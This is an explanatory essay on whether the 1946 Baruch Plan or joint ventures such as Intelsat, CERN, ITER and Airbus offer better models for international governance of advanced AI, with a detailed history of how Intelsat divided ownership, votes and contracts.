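# Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus as models for governing advanced AI, in place of the Baruch Plan

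## What was the Baruch Plan, and what is a joint venture between states?

The United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The plan would have created an international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and to license and inspect the rest. No great power could have vetoed the punishment of states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority never came into being.

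People are discussing the Baruch Plan again because of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who write about governing AI expect it to become as dangerous as atomic weapons, and they see the plan as the obvious precedent for an international body that could control it. Others prefer to start from joint ventures, in which several states or firms pool money, people or parts to build something and share the result. Their usual examples are the satellite consortium Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER and the aircraft maker Airbus.

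### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, with seats for Canada and each member of the Security Council. Its job was to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The American government needed a proposal to bring to the commission, and a committee headed by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, was put in charge of preparing one. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The other four were Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After about seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer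 and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The simplest approach would have been a treaty in which states renounced atomic weapons and accepted inspections. The consultants thought this would fail because making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve the same work until a very late stage. If states kept their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was intended for, and a government could suddenly change that intention. Barnard and colleagues considered the chances of security "hopeless" so long as nations carried on such work themselves.

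The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work out of national hands and give it to an Atomic Development Authority. The Authority alone would mine and refine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors and plants that produce plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as operating research reactors, making radioactive tracers for medicine and industry, and eventually running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with a substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs until the two are separated. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out. The consultants guessed that a state that diverted the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as the science changed,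 so they wanted the Authority to do its own research and know more than anyone it policed.

Under this arrangement, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended, and inspectors would only have to find it. The geologists and engineers who ran the Authority's own mines and plants would do most of the inspecting. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

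A government could still send soldiers into the Authority's plant on its own soil, and Barnard and colleagues admitted that a UN guard there would be "little more than a token". They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities within their own borders and would know that they had to hurry. This provides fairly modest security, because it protects against surprise attack and gives other countries time to respond, but leaves a determined state free to rearm openly. The consultants had no strong view on the Authority's legal form; they mentioned a UN commission and, in passing, "an international corporation".

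### Baruch's speech and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as American representative on the Commission, kept most of this design. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he asked that the Authority have "managerial control or ownership" of all atomic activities that might threaten world security, and power to control, inspect and license the others. It would also have the sole right to study atomic explosives.

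What he added was punishment. Baruch listed five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance. He left their severity to the negotiators, but suggested that individuals might be held responsible for violations on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members objects, so any of the five could block sanctions against itself. For atomic offences, Baruch therefore wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be no time for a long debate. A country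 starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was agreed and working, with punishments in place. It would also release its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee had estimated that sharing even the information needed for the UN talks might help a country five years away from a bomb build one as much as a year sooner. Barnard and colleagues had pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, which would leave the United States well placed if the scheme collapsed. Americans saw this timetable as ordinary caution, but a Soviet official could read it as a demand to hand over uranium and admit foreign surveyors while the only country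 with atomic bombs kept them until it was satisfied.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order by presenting a treaty that began with the ban, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946). He restated its terms two years later in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). States would promise never to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would pass its own laws against violators within six months. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The two sides moved closer in the autumn of 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises papers from Stalin's files, which show that he approved an offer of permanent international inspection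 that November. By December, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take their everyday decisions by majority. He would not give up the veto over sanctions. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

That report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had its veto, and two more reports followed. On 22 June 1948 the Council voted nine to two in favour of the majority plan, but the Soviet Union voted against it, which was enough to stop it (State Department, 1948). The Commission had declared itself deadlocked that year, and the General Assembly dissolved it in January 1952. The quarrel over the veto clause may have had little to do with the plan's failure, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme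 to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, before any of these talks began. Forty years later, in a remark quoted by the Wilson Center, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but the date of the crash programme is consistent with his account.

### Joint ventures, and how they differ

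Baruch-style control means an international authority that owns or licenses all dangerous work, inspects for violations and punishes them, with no state able to veto the punishment. The four joint ventures are much more limited.

Intelsat began in 1964, when a group of mostly Western states led by the United States agreed to build a single worldwide system of communications satellites. It later grew to more than a hundred members. The system provided telephone circuits and television links to its members' telecommunications operators.

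Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. The members pay for accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and their physicists use the machines and publish what they find.

China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, under an agreement they signed in 2006. Each member contributes most of its share in kind, as manufactured parts instead of money, and in return learns how to build a fusion reactor.

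Airbus started in 1970 as a partnership of French and West German aircraft makers with heavy support from their governments, and Spanish and British firms joined within the decade. It builds and sells airliners, and the partners divided the work among their factories.

The Baruch Plan and a joint venture differ first in which countries must join. A control system for atomic energy does little good if a capable country stays outside it, so the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) recommended that the system take effect only after every UN member "necessary to assure its success" had ratified the treaty. In practice, that gave the Soviet Union a veto over whether the plan took effect at all, apart from the question of vetoes within the system. A joint venture can begin with whichever countries are willing, as Airbus did with two.

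The two also differ in what they own. Baruch wanted the Authority to own or run the dangerous part of atomic energy in every country, from the ore onwards. The UN Atomic Energy Commission softened this a little by not insisting that the agency own the mines or ore still in the ground. A joint venture owns what its members have paid for together, such as a set of satellites or a particle accelerator, and has no claim on anything else they own.

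The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants considered the ban on work outside the common body essential to the rest of their plan, because their method of detection depended on it. The equivalent in a joint venture is exclusivity, a rule that members may develop the technology only through the venture. Joint ventures can have a stronger or weaker form of this rule, but they can also function without it. Several CERN members have run their own accelerators, and nobody regards this as cheating.

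Under the Baruch Plan, a violation would have been an international crime with a penalty fixed beforehand. The Commission's version added a possible right of self-defence for other states if the violation was grave. In a joint venture, a member that breaks the rules has usually failed to pay or to deliver. Its partners can take away its votes or its share of the work, and as a last resort they can expel it. These sanctions all work by withholding the product, so they have little force against a government that no longer wants it.

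The main benefit of Baruch-style control for its members would have been safety from their neighbours. They would also have received leased fuel, isotopes and electricity. Barnard and colleagues calculated that if atomic power spread widely, about half of it would come from the Authority's own plants, as a by-product. But no state would have surrendered its uranium for cheap electricity. In a joint venture, by contrast, states join to get the product, and they will argue for years over how much each gets.

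### Terms from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as skilled people can. Writers set different thresholds for AGI, so two proposals for an international AGI project may refer to different systems.

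Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. In training, a computer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine its output. These numbers are called weights, and once training is over they are, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model with far less compute than the original developer needed to train it.

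Compute is the closest of these to the uranium and separation plants of 1946. It is expensive and physical, it uses a great deal of electricity, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Because any stock of plutonium had to be in a particular country, Lilienthal's consultants could plan to spread stocks evenly so that no government would gain much by seizing its share. Weights are a file, so a government that copied them would have the whole model, and its partners might not notice.

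## Why do some writers on AI look to joint ventures instead?

Writers on AI took up the Baruch Plan and the joint ventures separately, and for some years rarely connected the two. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the atomic proposals of the 1940s for lessons that might apply to AI. They judged that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, the American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran, and many American officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race.

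Zaidi and Dafoe also found two problems that better diplomacy would probably not have solved. The first was that any system of control has to be introduced in stages, and each stage favours somebody, as Baruch's timetable favoured the United States. The second was that inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, which would have made the plants easier to bomb.

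Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe did not dismiss international control. The first of their nine lessons is that radical proposals can win serious official support in the right circumstances, and they thought it remarkable that the 1946 debate got as far as it did. They also warned that the episode is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. For further study they recommended other arms agreements, such as the naval treaties of the 1920s and the later nuclear treaties, but no joint ventures.

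### From CERN to Intelsat

Meanwhile, others were talking about a "CERN for AI", a phrase that has since acquired several meanings. The idea goes back at least to 2019, and at first it was often more about research capacity than danger. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), for example, lists CERN and the Human Brain Project, a big EU research programme, as possible inspirations for large European AI laboratories.

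The two lines of thought met in 2023. That spring three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported them, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Many other proposals followed. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a group that included Dafoe, sorted the possibilities into four bodies:

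- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build scientific consensus about risks and opportunities;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to develop or buy advanced AI and give many countries access to it;
- an AI Safety Project, to research how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

Of the institutions Ho and colleagues proposed, only the AI Safety Project is based on CERN and ITER. It would have a lot of compute and leading researchers, but it would get its AI models through agreements with the companies that develop them. For the Collaborative, which might build frontier AI itself, Ho and colleagues cited Gavi and the Global Fund, which supply vaccines and treatments to poorer countries. They also cited the IAEA's bank of reactor fuel and the Atomic Development Authority, which the Acheson–Lilienthal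 report and the Baruch Plan proposed in 1946. They therefore used the joint ventures as precedents for research, and the 1946 proposals as a precedent for an international body that holds a powerful technology.

Ho and colleagues had doubts about both bodies. AI companies might refuse to give the Safety Project proper access to their models, because its researchers could copy the weights or work out how to reproduce a model. The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work matters most. The Collaborative has a more basic problem, because to do any good it would have to spread access to advanced AI or give a broad coalition control of it, and either could also spread dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues suggested that it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, and said it was unclear whether it could work as a home for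 controlled technology.

Later the same year, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. They sorted the proposals into seven models, three of which are joint research, the distribution of benefits and the enforcement of restrictions. On this view CERN and the Baruch Plan address different problems and are not really competitors, though Maas and Villalobos left open whether one "hybrid" body might do several of these jobs. They also cautioned against analogies with organisations that governments set up decades ago. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. This caution applies to CERN (1954) and Intelsat (1964) about as much as to the Baruch Plan (1946).

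Proposals for joint ventures then shifted from safety research towards building frontier AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discussed a "joint AI megaproject" similar to CERN, ITER and the International Space Station. Its members would share a large computing cluster and might use it to train frontier models. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) proposed developing AGI through a joint venture like Intelsat.

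### Who rejects the Baruch Plan?

None of these writers argues for joint ventures as a more practical alternative to a hopeless Baruch Plan. MacAskill and Hadshar do not discuss the plan at all. They contrast Intelsat with CERN and the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones. They offer Intelsat as a complement to those models, and do not claim that it is clearly better or that an international AGI project is a good idea.

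Writers who do draw a discouraging lesson from the Baruch Plan tend to favour something other than joint ventures. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That points towards something like the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. It concludes that agreements on AI should make giving up sovereignty easier, which is still broadly Baruch's aim.

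Some people draw on both joint ventures and the Baruch Plan. The Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that launched an open call in April 2024 for a new intergovernmental organisation that would develop the most capable safe AI through a joint laboratory and "reliably ban" unsafe AI. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes the laboratory as a consortium of states and AI companies, open to all, with temporary advantages for the first seven to join. It names ITER and CERN as inspirations, but calls the Baruch Plan "the most appropriate inspiration". The coalition is too hopeful in describing the plan as having nearly achieved its goals. Zaidi and Dafoe found that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

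*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more conventional combination. It would place AI versions of the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, alongside a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Separate institutions would therefore handle control and joint development.

### The reasons for choosing joint ventures

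Joint ventures appeal to some writers on AI because governments have actually built them. MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multinational project in a technology with commercial and strategic value, and note that it had worldwide coverage five years after its founding. The Baruch Plan offers no comparable evidence because it was never carried out. But the Soviet Union was not a member of Intelsat or CERN, so their founders did not need the agreement with Moscow that Baruch failed to get. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals could reach an agreement over AI. ITER is a better precedent on that question because its members include the United States, Russia and China.

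Members of a joint venture also get something for joining. Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions and technical data. Ho and colleagues thought access to the Collaborative's AI could similarly reward countries for accepting rules, such as limits on military AI. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the gains from AGI could be so large that even a small share, on terms that favoured the United States, would be worth having.

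I think this would work better on the followers than on the leader, and the history of Intelsat supports that.

The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone. It invited its allies to join largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, so a country that leads in AI would need a similar motive to invite others. The problem that Ho and colleagues raised about the Collaborative also applies here. Intelsat could sell telephone circuits to anyone without giving the buyer a weapon, but a general-purpose AI model may be useful both for writing software and for attacking it.

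A few allies can start a joint venture without waiting for everyone else. Intelsat's founders signed their first agreement two years after Congress passed the law that began the process. They moved that quickly partly because Washington, fearing Soviet delay, kept the talks out of the UN. MacAskill and Hadshar think a small group would also be quicker for AGI, and safer with sensitive information, but they concede that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Ho and colleagues note a similar trade-off: clubs of like-minded states decide faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. Starting small makes agreement easier because it postpones dealing with the rivalry that Baruch's authority was supposed to address at the outset.

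Another reason is cost. Sastry and colleagues suggest that frontier AI could become as hard to fund alone as CERN's accelerators were. They cite a projection that, if past trends continued, training one leading model in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of American GDP, similar to the yearly cost of the Apollo programme. Guerreschi's coalition wants at least $15 billion initially and expects to need five to ten times more each year. Even at the lower rate, the sum needed would reach $375 billion after two years, whereas the coalition puts ITER's total cost at $20 billion.

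Sharing costs is a good reason for a joint venture among countries that could not otherwise afford frontier AI. It is a weaker reason for the United States, where private companies already pay for frontier AI. CERN was different because no company was going to build its accelerators. Sastry and colleagues give another reason to prefer an international project, arguing that private companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions that could affect all of humanity. They think a project would have more legitimacy if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region, but those conditions are hard to meet if it starts with only a few allies.

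The advantage most relevant to the Baruch Plan is that no government has to surrender sovereignty or admit inspectors before it receives anything. Sastry and colleagues describe how members could instead build trust by raising their contributions step by step, each in response to the others' contributions. A member worried about safety or security could withhold its money. Sastry and colleagues also argue that as contributions grow, a member becomes less likely to be hiding a project of similar size.

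That argument depends on the contributions being large compared with what each member could afford. Otherwise, a rich country could pay its share and still fund a second project at home, or let its companies run one. The venture's powers might also grow. Sastry and colleagues warn that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history, and that there is no general agreement on how to govern it. A joint venture's lack of power to punish, however, may matter less than it seems. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the veto that Baruch fought over probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war. If they are right, the lack of inspection is a more serious weakness than the lack of power to punish.

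Finally, AI is already a commercial technology with many uses. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main differences between AI and atomic energy in the 1940s, which governments funded and controlled and whose economic value was still unclear. An AI authority modeled on the Baruch Plan would have to take over or license part of an existing industry. A joint venture could instead hire AI companies, much as Intelsat had companies compete to build its satellites.

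The same generality makes AI harder to share safely. Sastry and colleagues find the comparison between AI chips and uranium encouraging because both are hard to produce and can be tracked, but they point out that it fails for model weights, since anyone with a copy has the model. Knowing how a bomb works, by contrast, has seldom been enough to build one. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI will matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and see limited membership as the solution. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, it gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A member that was ahead of its partners would therefore still have a reason to extend its lead.

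## How did Intelsat share ownership and control of a satellite system?

In early 1964 the United States was still the only country that had launched communications satellites. It shared ownership of Intelsat on terms that gave it a majority of the votes until 1973.

### Why Washington wanted partners

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T acted first, asking the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for permission to launch an experimental satellite. It hoped to have a working system soon afterwards. The request surprised the government, which had no policy on such satellites, as Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites*.

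AT&T planned to use satellites at medium altitude. These move across the sky, so a network needs dozens of them, and every ground station needs an expensive antenna that can follow them. Such a system was acceptable for calls between North America and western Europe, which made up most of the traffic, but poorer countries were unlikely to benefit much. The alternative was a geostationary satellite, which orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator once a day and so appears to stand still. Three of these can serve almost the whole world, and their ground stations are simpler, but in 1960 nobody had put a satellite into such an orbit.

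The Kennedy administration wanted satellites to help it compete with the Soviet Union, as well as to make calls to Europe cheaper. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both in May. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race but behind in communications satellites, so the United States could hope for an early victory with the network. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's history for Forethought, officials also wanted to bring satellites and American culture to developing countries before the Soviet Union could. They thought AT&T would neglect those countries, and the State Department did not want a company to conduct such political negotiations with foreign governments.

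Congress then had to decide who would own the American share. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership, and Senator Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to take the lead. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) describes Kennedy's compromise, a private company under government supervision. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created this company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. Telecommunications companies, including AT&T, could hold half its shares, and the public bought the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the President appointed three more directors. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling its shares in June 1964.

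The US government may deserve less credit for steering the industry towards geostationary satellites than MacAskill and Hadshar give it. They say it did so partly because the armed forces preferred these satellites. But papers from 1964 in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show that the Defense Department was then planning a medium-altitude system, and that the congressman Chet Holifield warned the President that a geostationary one would not meet military specifications. COMSAT still regarded the choice as open. Whalen attributes COMSAT's eventual decision to several reasons, including cost.

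### Bargaining with Europe

In a paper for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, American negotiators wrote that their bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, "when we have a monopoly of the boosters" (launch rockets). Any European launch was several years away.

COMSAT wanted to deal with each country separately. Some European governments had been interested in only renting circuits, which American officials recognised would give the United States the most control. But 22 European governments had formed a conference on satellite communications, and in March 1964 its representative told Washington that they were "determined to negotiate in common". MacAskill and Hadshar report that the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. By negotiating together, they still got part-ownership and a promise to renegotiate everything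 within a few years. The Americans expected to lose influence in the renegotiation, but the choices they cared about most would be made early.

The United States had also been proposing talks with the Soviet Union since February 1963, and the Soviet government accepted a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended waiting until June, when the talks with Europe would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". At the meeting in Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to giving the United States majority control on the basis of telephone traffic. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. That position would have been hard to defend at the UN, whose members were likely to insist on one vote per country.

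The founders opened two linked agreements for signature on 20 August 1964. Governments signed the first, and each chose an organisation to sign the second, which covered money and operations. Britain chose the Postmaster General, Italy chose the company Telespazio, Japan chose the company KDD, and the United States chose COMSAT. This allowed state monopolies and private companies to invest together.

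### How the votes worked

A member's ownership share and votes were based on its quota, which was its percentage of the cost. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, which raised the American figure by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Twelve smaller European members shared the remaining 9.9%, with Vatican City holding the smallest quota, 0.05%.

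MacAskill and Hadshar put the American quota at 60.1%, probably a transposition of 61.0%, the only figure that makes the nineteen quotas add up to 100%. The difference matters because newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion. An American quota of 61.0% would then fall to 50.6%, still a majority, but one of 60.1% would fall to 49.9%.

An Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed the system. Signatories with a quota of at least 1.5% had a seat, and smaller ones could combine their quotas to get one. The committee had to seek unanimity, but if it failed, a simple majority of the votes cast could decide ordinary matters. The United States could therefore decide these matters alone, as long as enough other members attended.

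Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support. They included the choice of satellites, budgets, charges to users, large contracts and launches. The members in favour together had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held alone, which at the start meant 73.5%. If the committee had not agreed within sixty days, the margin on some matters fell to 8.5 points, or 69.5% of the vote.

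| Members in favour | Votes at the start (%) | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after 60 days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

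The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the talks to counterbalance the Europeans, and their quotas added up to exactly 8.5%. With their support, the United States was still four points short of the normal threshold and needed some European votes, but after sixty days it needed none. A united Europe could delay these decisions but not block them, and no one could pass them over US opposition.

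The sixty-day rule covered only decisions needed for the first satellite and for the basic global system that the founders planned for 1967. It did not apply to user charges, standards for ground stations or COMSAT's fee as manager. At first the Europeans could block decisions on those matters indefinitely, provided that members with no more than about four points voted with the United States. They would lose that power as Intelsat grew, because once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could supply the 12.5 points the United States needed. New members therefore made the United States less dependent on Europe, even though they reduced the American share.

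According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The Europeans may still have been dissatisfied, because members who expect to lose after sixty days have good reason to settle before then.

American control came from COMSAT's role as manager of the system as well as from votes. COMSAT drew up the annual programmes and budgets, recommended which satellites to buy, chose the contractors and signed the contracts. The committee set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. Pelton, who worked for COMSAT in the 1960s, recalls that his boss, John Johnson, was both a vice president of COMSAT and chairman of the committee that supervised the company.

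### What members paid and received

Members jointly owned the satellites and the facilities that tracked and controlled them, but the ground stations that connected the satellites to telephone networks belonged to the countries or companies that built them. The committee had to approve each ground station. Intelsat bought launches but did not pay to develop rockets, except to adapt them to carry its satellites.

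The founders expected the shared part of the system to cost $200 million. COMSAT's quota was $122 million, Britain's was $16.8 million and Vatican City's was $100,000. If the cost rose, members could decline to pay more and let others take over part of their quotas.

Telephone operators then paid for the circuits they used. The committee set the charge high enough to cover running costs, recover the cost of the satellites and provide a return on capital. Members received the money for the satellites and the return in proportion to their quotas. A country that used the satellites heavily relative to its investment therefore paid the others, while a light user could profit from its investment.

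Members also got access to technology, though with more restrictions than MacAskill and Hadshar's description of "free access" suggests. Contractors had to disclose inventions that came directly out of their work for Intelsat, and companies in any member country could use them without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system. A French company had no right under the agreement to use an American invention in a French satellite network, and contractors did not have to share anything about rockets.

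Contracts also disappointed Europeans. The committee and COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and could spread work among members according to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American firms had a long lead, so they won most of the work. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States received none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third, and between 28% and 37% on the fourth. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat spent 92% of its money there.

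Buying from the best bidder probably helped Intelsat move quickly. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft before the agreements existed, and the founders accepted the contract. NASA launched the satellite on 6 April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel, and Whalen estimates that it had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at nearly a tenth of the price.

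Intelsat achieved global coverage in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the Moon landing on television. That was quick for an international project, though nearly two years later than the founders had planned. Whalen adds that the cost of a circuit to telephone companies eventually fell from almost $100,000 to a few thousand dollars. Much of that fall was due to better satellites, and for more than a decade Intelsat had no serious competitor whose prices could be compared with its own.

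### What kept rivals out

The governments that founded Intelsat declared in the preamble to the interim agreements that they wanted "a single global commercial communications satellite system". None of the articles forbids a member to build a regional system, although MacAskill and Hadshar write that the agreements disallowed them. Members could leave on three months' notice. The harshest penalties were for failing to pay. A member that was three months late lost its rights, and the committee could then treat it as having withdrawn.

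Intelsat's exclusivity came instead from American control of rockets. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. Bundy (1965) informed the agencies concerned in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, and the policy is usually called NSAM 338. It ruled out American help that significantly encouraged foreign satellite systems. The United States would consider assisting with satellites or rockets only if the other government promised in writing to follow Intelsat's rules.

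Two years later, Johnson approved a softer version, which Rostow (1967) sent to the agencies as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. Officials could refuse to share commercial technology only if it was critical to developing communications satellites and they concluded that the buyer would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system. The same limits applied to launches. Officials did not have to take the buyer's word, and they could enforce their decision by denying an export licence. Ground stations and ordinary scientific publications were exempt.

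The United States found it hard to make exceptions even for friendly countries. Canada wanted satellites for its own domestic network, which did not threaten Intelsat much. In a memorandum now in the US National Archives, an American official warned that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, it would have no grounds for refusing the Europeans. Canada would have to coordinate its plans fully with Intelsat.

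France and West Germany provided the main test. In June 1967 they merged their satellite projects into Symphonie, which was to have two satellites over the Atlantic. The CIA thought they hoped to catch up with American industry, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain influence within it. The two governments called Symphonie experimental, but French officials soon indicated that they saw it as the first stage of a working system. By 1969 France was asking how the United States would react if Symphonie carried telephone and television signals for African countries.

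Symphonie also showed how expensive it was to catch up. Between 1967 and 1970 its budget rose from $40 million to almost $130 million, and its first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. France and West Germany had agreed to divide the contracts equally, and the CIA reported that having to reshuffle the work several times to keep the balance caused delays. Intelsat avoided that problem by letting American firms win most of the work.

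In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA to launch the project's satellites. NASA offered to launch them for a fee if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor, and decided to wait for Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together.

### The 1973 agreements and Ariane

Governments began renegotiating Intelsat in Washington in February 1969. They finished in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. Under these agreements, the United States could no longer have more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Intelsat's own staff would take over from COMSAT as manager by 1979. Each government also gained one vote in a new assembly, while a board representing the larger investors ran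 the business.

Members could now set up regional systems if these were technically compatible with Intelsat and would not cause it "significant economic harm". Intelsat would review each proposal, but its findings were only recommendations. The meaning of "region" was open to argument. France wanted it to cover countries that shared a language and history, such as France and its former colonies in Africa.

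The United States had lost control over Intelsat's decisions but could still decide which satellites to launch. In October 1970 a senior State Department official told the Europeans that Washington would launch their satellites unless Intelsat found against them. The Europeans took this to mean that they needed just over a third of the votes. Four months later the official wrote that two-thirds of Intelsat's members would have to vote in favour. Anyone who needed an American rocket would therefore in practice have had to follow Intelsat's recommendation, even though the treaty did not make it binding.

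Europa II failed on its first launch in November 1971, and the European governments cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not launch Symphonie before 1976, so France and West Germany went back to NASA, which launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the launch contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat.

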